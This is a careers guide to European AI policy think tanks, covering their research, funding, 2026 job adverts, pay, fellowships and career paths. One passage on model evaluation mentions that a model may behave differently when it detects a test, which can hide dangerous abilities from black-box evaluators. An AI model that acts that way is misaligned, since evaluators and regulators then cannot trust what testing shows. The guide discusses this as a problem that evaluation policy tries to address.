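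Besides AI, interface works on subjects including cybersecurity, online platforms, computer chips and government surveillance. Only two of the nine policy proposals in its register entry, Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), are mainly about AI.

The AI work at interface has two parts. The AI Systems, Markets & Governance programme studies how AI capabilities, competition between companies and government rules affect one another. The other deals with skills and workers. In September 2026, for example, it published *Germany's AI Divide*, on startups, industry and the competition for talent.

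#### A different view of AI risk

In May 2026, for example, interface sent members of parliament, the Chancellery and four ministries a 58-page paper proposing that the law treat large AI computing clusters separately from ordinary data centres. Operators would have to meet minimum standards for energy efficiency, adjust their electricity use to the needs of the grid, and publish how heavily they use their computers and how much computing they get from each unit of energy. Before a cluster gets a permit, someone would have to check that the grid can cope with it.

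A researcher on extreme risks would ask different questions about the same data centre, such as which models a company trains there, whether a foreign state could steal them and whether the government would notice a dangerous training run. KIRA's study on computing capacity at least covered protection against hackers. The two approaches overlap a little, because data on how companies use their clusters could also help a government keep track of AI development, but interface's paper is about managing energy use.

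Neither kind of work is better in itself, but an applicant whose main concern is catastrophic risk should look closely at the particular programme and ask what its next few papers will be about. In March 2026, interface advertised for people who either could evaluate advanced AI systems or had expertise in the economics and politics of AI, so some of its work may be closer to AI safety.

#### Size and funding

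interface reported only 0.30 full-time equivalents to the lobby register for 2025. This figure counts time spent on advocacy, such as talking to members of parliament and appearing at committee hearings, and says little about the size of the organisation. Salaries are a better guide. They cost €1,796,318 in 2024, according to interface's *Financial Transparency*. If the average post costs between €55,000 and €70,000, that pays for roughly 26 to 33 full-time posts.

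interface had 27 funders in 2024. Foundations provided 72% of its income and public grants 19%. The Hewlett Foundation gave the most, about €606,000, followed by Luminate with €350,000. Companies provided about 1%, and interface generally refuses money from companies that its work directly affects.

The long list of funders makes interface's funding look more secure than it is. In 2025, Stiftung Mercator gave €890,001–900,000, about 55% of all donations. The Carl Zeiss Foundation gave €260,001–270,000 for research on skilled workers in AI. Much of the money is earmarked for particular programmes, so one programme can run out of funds even when interface as a whole is financially sound.

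In its accounts for 2024, interface lists spending items that add up to €2,311,899, about €456,000 more than that year's income, although another spending total on the same page is €2,508,000. The shortfall doesn't necessarily mean that interface is in trouble. The foundation grants it lists come to almost €2 million, well above the €1.35 million it counts as income from foundations, which suggests that it spreads some grants over several years. Candidates could still reasonably ask about the shortfall in an interview.

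#### Recent jobs

The March 2026 advertisement was for a policy researcher in the AI Systems, Markets & Governance programme. Applications closed on 8 March. The researcher was to work closely with a senior colleague, collect and analyse data with programming languages such as R or Python, and help draft and check publications. Other duties included interviews, workshops and fundraising. The contract was for two years, with the possibility of a permanent post afterwards, and the researcher could work from anywhere in Germany.

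This is a more clearly defined job than KIRA is likely to offer, and having a senior colleague is an advantage for someone still learning to do policy research. But less of the work concerns the most dangerous uses of AI. interface's autumn 2026 vacancy, for a researcher in its Digital Public Sphere programme, was even further from AI safety.

### Pour Demain

Pour Demain has legal entities in Switzerland, Belgium and Germany. It works on AI safety and on development aid, where it tries to direct money to the most cost-effective health and anti-poverty programmes. In early 2026 it planned to grow to more than 15 staff across the three countries, according to its *(Senior) Operations Specialist* job posting.

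Pour Demain Europe is the branch that works on AI policy from Brussels. In August 2026 it had five staff and wanted to grow to more than ten, and Pour Demain advertised for a managing director to lead this growth. The branch was building its own leadership and structure, though the Pour Demain board still oversaw it. It also has team members in Switzerland and lists work with the Swiss parliament among its achievements.

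Five more posts at €55,000 each would cost €275,000 a year, more than KIRA received from all its donors in 2025. The cost would probably be higher, because managing director is a senior post. The advertisements mention major philanthropic funders but do not name them. Applicants may want to ask whether Pour Demain already has the money for its planned growth.

#### Swiss politics and the 2027 summit

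In Switzerland, Pour Demain deals directly with parliament and the federal administration and says it has helped shape the agenda of the 2027 summit in Geneva. The summit is an unusual opportunity for a small organisation because the host government has a large say in what other governments discuss. Members of parliament from several parties have asked for global AI risks to be at the centre of the summit. This request fits Pour Demain's aims, but it doesn't show that Pour Demain persuaded them.

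Since the government opposed the motion on a binding agreement, the summit may produce no more than a joint statement. Pour Demain gave its managing director and its operations specialist tasks connected with the summit, so anyone who joins in 2027 should ask what the Swiss team will do once it is over.

#### AI Office staffing and access to models

Much of Pour Demain's work in Brussels concerns whether regulators and outside experts can check what AI companies tell them. Its report on the AI Office dealt with one obstacle, the lack of staff. Pour Demain followed it with a joint statement by non-profits, companies and individual experts. The recommended 160 staff look ambitious compared with the evaluation unit's 36, although the two figures do not cover exactly the same work.

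The other obstacle is limited access to models. In a black-box test, outside evaluators send prompts to a model and see only its answers. They may miss a dangerous ability if the model refuses a prompt or behaves differently when it detects a test. Pour Demain has developed a framework for "glass-box" evaluations, which would give outsiders deeper access. In general, deeper access can mean seeing a model's internal workings, testing a version without safeguards or reading documents about its training.

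Companies have reasons to resist, because wider access to a model's internals increases the risk that someone steals the model or learns trade secrets. A workable proposal therefore has to specify who gets access, to what and under which security rules. This is a good example of policy work that needs technical knowledge, and it bears directly on enforcement now that the AI Office can demand access to models.

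Pour Demain says it shaped the Code of Practice's provisions on evaluator access, serious incidents and enforcement. As with CeSIA and SaferAI, this is its own account. It also says it coordinated AI safety groups during the drafting, which applicants can check with other participants.

#### Which jobs are in Switzerland

The posts in the table are from 2026, and the deadlines have passed.

| Post | Deadline | Location | Main duties |
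|---|---|---|---|
| Managing director, Pour Demain Europe | 31 August | Brussels, or remote with regular time there | Lead the team's growth, set up hiring and management, deal with the board and funders |
| (Senior) advisor, AI safety: policy track | 31 August | Brussels | Meet EU officials, write policy proposals, answer consultations |
| (Senior) advisor, AI safety: research track | 31 August | Flexible, with frequent trips to Brussels | Research access to models, standards, incident reporting and ways to verify companies' claims |
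| (Senior) operations specialist | 15 March | Bern, Zurich, Berlin or Brussels, with some remote work possible | Handle finance, legal compliance, grant applications, events and IT |

Only the operations post explicitly offered a Swiss base, and it served the development aid work as well as the AI team. A researcher might be able to live in Switzerland and travel, but Pour Demain did not promise this. Someone who wants to work on Swiss AI policy from Bern or Zurich would do well to ask Pour Demain how much of the job would concern Switzerland before relying on an advertisement.

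## Getting a first job and moving on from it

Beginners will find few jobs at these organisations. Most of the posts advertised in 2026 called for professional experience, a research record or fluent French. The clearest exception is interface, which regularly hires students.

### What the 2026 advertisements asked for

The table compares nine posts from 2026. The details come from the organisations' own advertisements, such as interface's *Student Assistant (m/f/d) "AI Workforce & Innovation" (Remote)*. Only the salary and the September deadline for CeSIA's head of policy analysis come from Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board*. Language levels follow the European scale from A1 (beginner) to C2 (close to native). Pay is before tax and for a full-time year unless the table gives another period. All the fixed deadlines have passed.

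| Job and deadline | Experience | Languages | Place and right to work | Pay | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| interface, student assistant, AI workforce (27 September) | None, but must be enrolled at a university | English C1 | Registered resident in Germany | €1,257 a month for 20 hours a week | Up to two years |
| interface, student assistant, computer chips (15 November) | Enrolled student with research skills and basic Excel | English C2 | Resident in Germany | €15.90 an hour | Six months, extendable to two years |
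| interface, AI policy researcher (8 March) | "Demonstrated experience" in AI, markets and policy | Fluent English, German B2 | Based in Germany | €45,600–52,800 | Two years, then possibly permanent |
| interface, researcher on online platforms (22 November) | Relevant degree or equivalent experience | English C1 | Based in Brussels | €49,200–52,800 | Two years, then possibly permanent |
| SaferAI, research scientist (no fixed deadline, early 2026) | Significant research background in AI or in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks | No French needed | Paris or London preferred, remote possible | $65,000–80,000 outside the US | Not stated |
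| CeSIA, head of policy analysis (22 May, then 30 September) | Management, ideally also AI policy analysis | No French needed | Paris, or remote in Europe | €60,000–80,000 | Not stated |
| CeSIA, head of communications or communications lead (22 May) | Not stated | Fluent French and English | Paris, or remote in the EU or UK | Not stated | Not stated |
| CeSIA, operations and executive associate (22 May) | Not stated | Fluent French and English | Paris, or remote in the EU or UK | Not stated | Not stated |
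| Pour Demain Europe, (senior) adviser (31 August) | Professional experience in AI safety or governance | Excellent English; German or French a plus | Brussels or frequent trips there; must already have the right to work, no visa sponsorship | "Competitive", no figure | Not stated |

KIRA is not in the table. With so few staff, it probably has vacancies only rarely.

Language requirements depend mostly on whom the employee has to talk to. SaferAI did not need a research scientist to speak French, but in an earlier advertisement for a Head of Policy, it wanted a French speaker to deal with the French government before the Paris summit. CeSIA asked for French in communications and operations but not in policy analysis. English is therefore enough for much of the research, even in Paris, but work with the national government or press usually requires the local language.

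CeSIA advertised its head of policy analysis job twice within a few months. Either it did not find the right person in the first round or the person it hired did not stay. In both cases the problem seems to be a shortage of experienced people, which does little to help beginners find work.

Pay is more negotiable in senior roles. Pour Demain told candidates for managing director that it would consider matching or exceeding their previous salary, even beyond its normal salary policy, but it made no such offer to advisers.

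### Where beginners can get in

interface's student jobs come up often. It advertised *Student assistant in AI Governance (m/f/d)* in 2024 and *Student assistant in AI Governance Industrial Policy (m/f/d)* in May 2025. In early 2026 it looked for a student to work on platform regulation, through the job portal of TU Berlin, and two more student jobs followed that autumn. Another one in 2027 is likely, though it may not be about AI.

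The 2026 assistant on AI and the workforce was to review literature, check footnotes, prepare briefings and help design surveys. This is training in policy research, though the subject was the labour market rather than AI safety. The pay works out at about €14.50 an hour.

CeSIA also has fellows and junior analysts, who report to its head of policy analysis. None of its three posts in May 2026 was at that level, so people who want such a role could write to CeSIA directly, preferably with a piece of their own analysis.

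The most realistic way into SaferAI or Pour Demain is a placement that someone else pays for. In *Support Talos AI Policy Placements*, Talos Network, which trains people for careers in European AI policy, lists SaferAI, Pour Demain and interface among the hosts for its six-month placements. It doesn't name KIRA or CeSIA, but the list is incomplete.

So these organisations are starting points mainly for people who arrive through a student job or a funded placement. For most others they are a good second employer, and it makes sense to apply more widely for the first job, for example to the Global Public Policy Institute (GPPi), another Berlin think tank. In late summer 2026, GPPi was looking for a master's or doctoral student to work on AI and economic security for 12 to 20 hours a week. It preferred German at B2 level but did not require it, and it especially encouraged science and engineering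 students to apply.

### One student's options

A master's student in Berlin with C1 English, B1 German and no policy job so far would find none of the fixed-deadline posts in the table open in early December 2026. SaferAI's post may be gone too, and the student probably lacks the research background for it.

In September the same student met all the formal requirements for interface's AI workforce job, which paid €1,257 a month. The next advertisement of this kind is the obvious one to wait for. Four changes could open up other posts:

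- Better English, at C2, would have opened the job on computer chips. At 20 hours a week it paid about €1,380 a month, roughly €120 more. That is a poor return on the effort of reaching C2.
- Better German, at B2, would have opened nothing by itself, because interface also wanted experience from its AI policy researcher.
- A finished degree in a relevant subject and a move to Brussels could have opened the post on online platforms, at €49,200 or more. interface did not ask for German there, but it did want a strong grasp of digital regulation.
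- A year or two as a student assistant would provide some experience. German at B2 would then be the main thing missing for the AI policy researcher post, which paid at least €3,800 a month.

The student should therefore look for a student job first and take German lessons alongside it. Even then, interface might decide that a student job is not enough experience, and other applicants may have more. A student from outside the EU should also find out early what a German residence permit allows after graduation, because GPPi told international applicants that they needed a visa that allows part-time work, and Pour Demain would not sponsor a visa.

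### How selection works

SaferAI has the most demanding process of the three organisations that describe theirs:

1. The screening call is probably a check on motivation, availability and whether the candidate understands the job. Applicants should read one of SaferAI's risk models beforehand and have an opinion on it.
2. SaferAI pays candidates to complete a work test and then interviews them about their approach. They need to produce good work and also explain their choices. One way to practise is to build a small risk model of a single harm, such as a cyberattack on a hospital. The candidate should know which estimate is the weakest and what evidence would improve it.
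3. In the three-day paid trial, candidates work directly with the team. SaferAI can see how they handle feedback and unfinished work, and they can see whether they like the place. Anyone with a full-time job will need to take leave.

Pour Demain's application process starts with a form that takes five to ten minutes. Applicants enter their years of experience in several areas, their most relevant previous role and two or three thinkers who have influenced them. They must also say which two organisations, other than Pour Demain, they would fund with $1 million to strengthen AI governance, and for what work.

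The grant question tests whether applicants know who does what in the field and can set priorities. Listing two famous names without giving reasons would be a weak answer. "SaferAI, to send more experts to the committees that write AI standards" is better because it identifies a specific gap. The answer has to be short, but it is worth working out in advance why nobody else is funding the work, since an interviewer may well ask.

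Pour Demain reviewed applications as they came in, with a first deadline on 17 August and a final one two weeks later. Late applicants may have been competing with people already in interviews.

interface asks for a letter of no more than one page and a CV without a photo, in a single PDF. Applicants for the AI policy researcher post also had to include certificates. Interviews take place online. A one-page limit tests whether someone can choose what matters, which is much of the skill in writing for politicians. Most of the page should go to one relevant piece of work, such as a seminar paper, and what it found. Mistakes are costly in an application for a job that includes checking other people's footnotes.

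Applicants should also have a writing sample ready, as GPPi asks everyone on its shortlist for one.

### Getting evidence of ability first

The easiest evidence to produce is a short policy brief that anyone can read online. It should answer a question that an official faces, such as who must act when Germany's new institute finds a dangerous model. A student could also respond to a public consultation, such as the Commission's current one on fundamental rights assessments.

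The next step up is a course, such as one of BlueDot Impact's introductory courses on AI safety. BlueDot is a poor source of advice on European careers, though. It says on its page about them that it lacks expertise, and the newest resource there dates from 2022.

ML4Good runs eight-day residential bootcamps for about 20 people at a time, with one track for technical work and another for governance and strategy. CeSIA's team created the bootcamps, and some alumni have gone on to work at the French organisations CeSIA and SaferAI. Tuition, accommodation and meals are free, according to ML4Good (2026), but participants pay for their own travel unless they qualify for help.

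The two most recent governance bootcamps in France took place in September and October 2026, with applications due on 1 July. Applications for the spring 2026 round were due on 8 February, and participants had to do 10 to 20 hours of preparation. ML4Good has been recruiting teachers for the first quarter of 2027, so another round is coming and applications could close early that year. The application form for the summer round took 30 to 45 minutes, and ML4Good rejected applications with answers written by AI.

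The Talos Fellowship leads most directly to a job. It consists of eight weeks of online reading and discussion, a week in Brussels and, for many fellows, a paid placement of four to six months. Each fellow also publishes a policy brief. Applicants need a first degree, and Talos Network strongly prefers EU citizens. Selection has up to four stages:

1. a written application, which takes less than an hour;
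2. a 90-minute test task and a 30-minute automated interview;
3. a live interview with Talos staff;
4. an interview with the host organisation, where necessary.

Fellows who do not find a host still get the training. Applications for the spring 2026 group closed in October 2025, and an Effective Altruism listing gave 27 April 2026 as the deadline for the following round. If Talos keeps this schedule, the next chance will be in spring 2027. In 2024, when the programme was called the EU Tech Policy Fellowship, fellows on placements received €2,000 a month, according to *Applications for the EU Tech Policy Fellowship*. Talos now budgets €20,000 for a six-month junior placement, but some of that may go on other costs.

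Places are scarce. In *My Experience as a Talos Fellow*, Mason-Williams describes being one of 20 people chosen from thousands of applicants, an acceptance rate of 1% or less.

An alternative outside the EU is the summer fellowship in London run by GovAI, a research organisation. It is meant to help people start or speed up careers in AI governance. The next one runs from 7 June to 27 August 2027.

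#### Do the programmes work?

Talos reports that 70% of its alumni from 2022 to 2025 (58 of 83) moved into jobs in AI policy or safety. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* looked at more than 600 people from nine fellowships, including Talos, and found that around 80% were still working in AI safety. More than 10% had gone on to another fellowship, so one programme does not always lead straight to a job.

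These figures are weak evidence of what the programmes add, because people who can beat thousands of other applicants might have found a job in AI policy anyway. A fair test would compare fellows with applicants who only just missed a place. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, an audit of 17 programmes, found that none had published such a comparison.

Employers' opinions are somewhat better evidence. According to Talos Network, Talos ranked second as a source of policy talent in a 2025 survey of AI safety organisations by the careers adviser 80,000 Hours. A placement also lets an employer watch someone work for six months, which no course can do.

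### How four people got there

Public biographies show which backgrounds these organisations have hired from, but they omit rejected applicants. They also overrepresent senior staff, since student assistants rarely have a profile page.

- Jimmy Farrell worked on the AI Act in the secretariat of the European Parliament's internal market committee and also has experience in public affairs consulting, according to the OECD profile *Jimmy Farrell*. At Pour Demain, Farrell became EU AI policy lead and later co-lead.
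- David Marti has a background in physics, data science and technology policy. Before leading Pour Demain's AI policy work, Marti worked for the Swiss Federal Office for the Environment and a renewable energy company (Weblaw's *David Marti*).
- Chloé Touzet took a doctorate in social policy at Oxford and did research on employment and social affairs at the OECD before becoming SaferAI's head of policy. The doctorate was about taxes and benefits, according to the OECD profile *Chloé Touzet*.
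- Anton Leicht of KIRA had worked in German and EU politics and has a master's degree from the London School of Economics, according to MINT Research.

All four had worked elsewhere first, three in or around government. Only Leicht's biography mentions academic work on AI. Knowing how institutions work seems to have helped them at least as much as specialising early, though AI policy was a much smaller field when some of them joined. Pour Demain now wants its advisers to have already worked in AI safety or governance, so a newcomer with Marti's background might find it harder to get hired there.

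### Where the jobs lead

Moves to other think tanks are the easiest to document. Kilian Vieth-Ditlmann worked on surveillance at Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, as interface was then called, and went on to lead the policy team at AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns on the social effects of algorithms (AlgorithmWatch's *Kilian Vieth-Ditlmann (he/him)*). Leicht is now a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, according to Leicht's website. Leicht has also written for *Foreign Affairs* and the *Washington Post*. Articles under a candidate's own name help with employers in other countries, where contacts in Berlin may count for little.

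#### The AI Office and safety institutes

Talos alumni now work at the EU's AI Office, the British AI safety institute and national parliaments, which shows that people can move from short think tank placements into public bodies. Talos does not say how many of these alumni had worked at one of the five organisations covered here. Staff who work on SaferAI's and CeSIA's contracts with the AI Office have an advantage because officials there already know their work.

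Many important jobs in the EU institutions are open only to EU citizens, which is why Talos prefers EU citizens. A Swiss citizen at Pour Demain could be unable to apply for some posts at the AI Office, even with expert knowledge of the AI Act.

#### National ministries

According to 2020 advice for Europeans, people in Germany rarely move between think tanks and the civil service, because officials usually join for life. The recent cases do little to contradict this. Farrell and Marti moved from public institutions to a think tank, but neither institution was German. Leicht's biography mentions German politics, but this may not refer to a civil service post.

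Someone who wants a career in a German ministry would therefore do better to apply to ministries early than to count on a think tank job leading there. The new German safety institute could become an exception, because it will need specialists the civil service lacks, but much depends on what it can pay them.

Government placements are also harder to arrange than think tank placements. Most of Talos's money has come from a single American funder, and some public institutions cannot accept staff paid this way. Talos is trying to raise €200,000 from other donors for government placements.

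#### AI companies

Companies pay far more. In January 2026 Anthropic was advertising a policy post in Paris with a base salary of €215,000–255,000, at least two and a half times the top salary for CeSIA's head of policy analysis. Anthropic wanted someone who had worked on campaigns to change policy in France, experience that CeSIA's staff get. The post was for experienced people, so the salary doesn't show what someone could earn after two years at a think tank.

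Some people do move between industry and policy. SaferAI's senior adviser Cornelia Kutterer used to run EU government affairs at Microsoft. But the 2020 advice also warned that continental Europeans view such moves with more suspicion than Americans do. Anyone who leaves for a company may find it harder to return as an independent critic, particularly to an organisation like SaferAI that grades the company's safety work.
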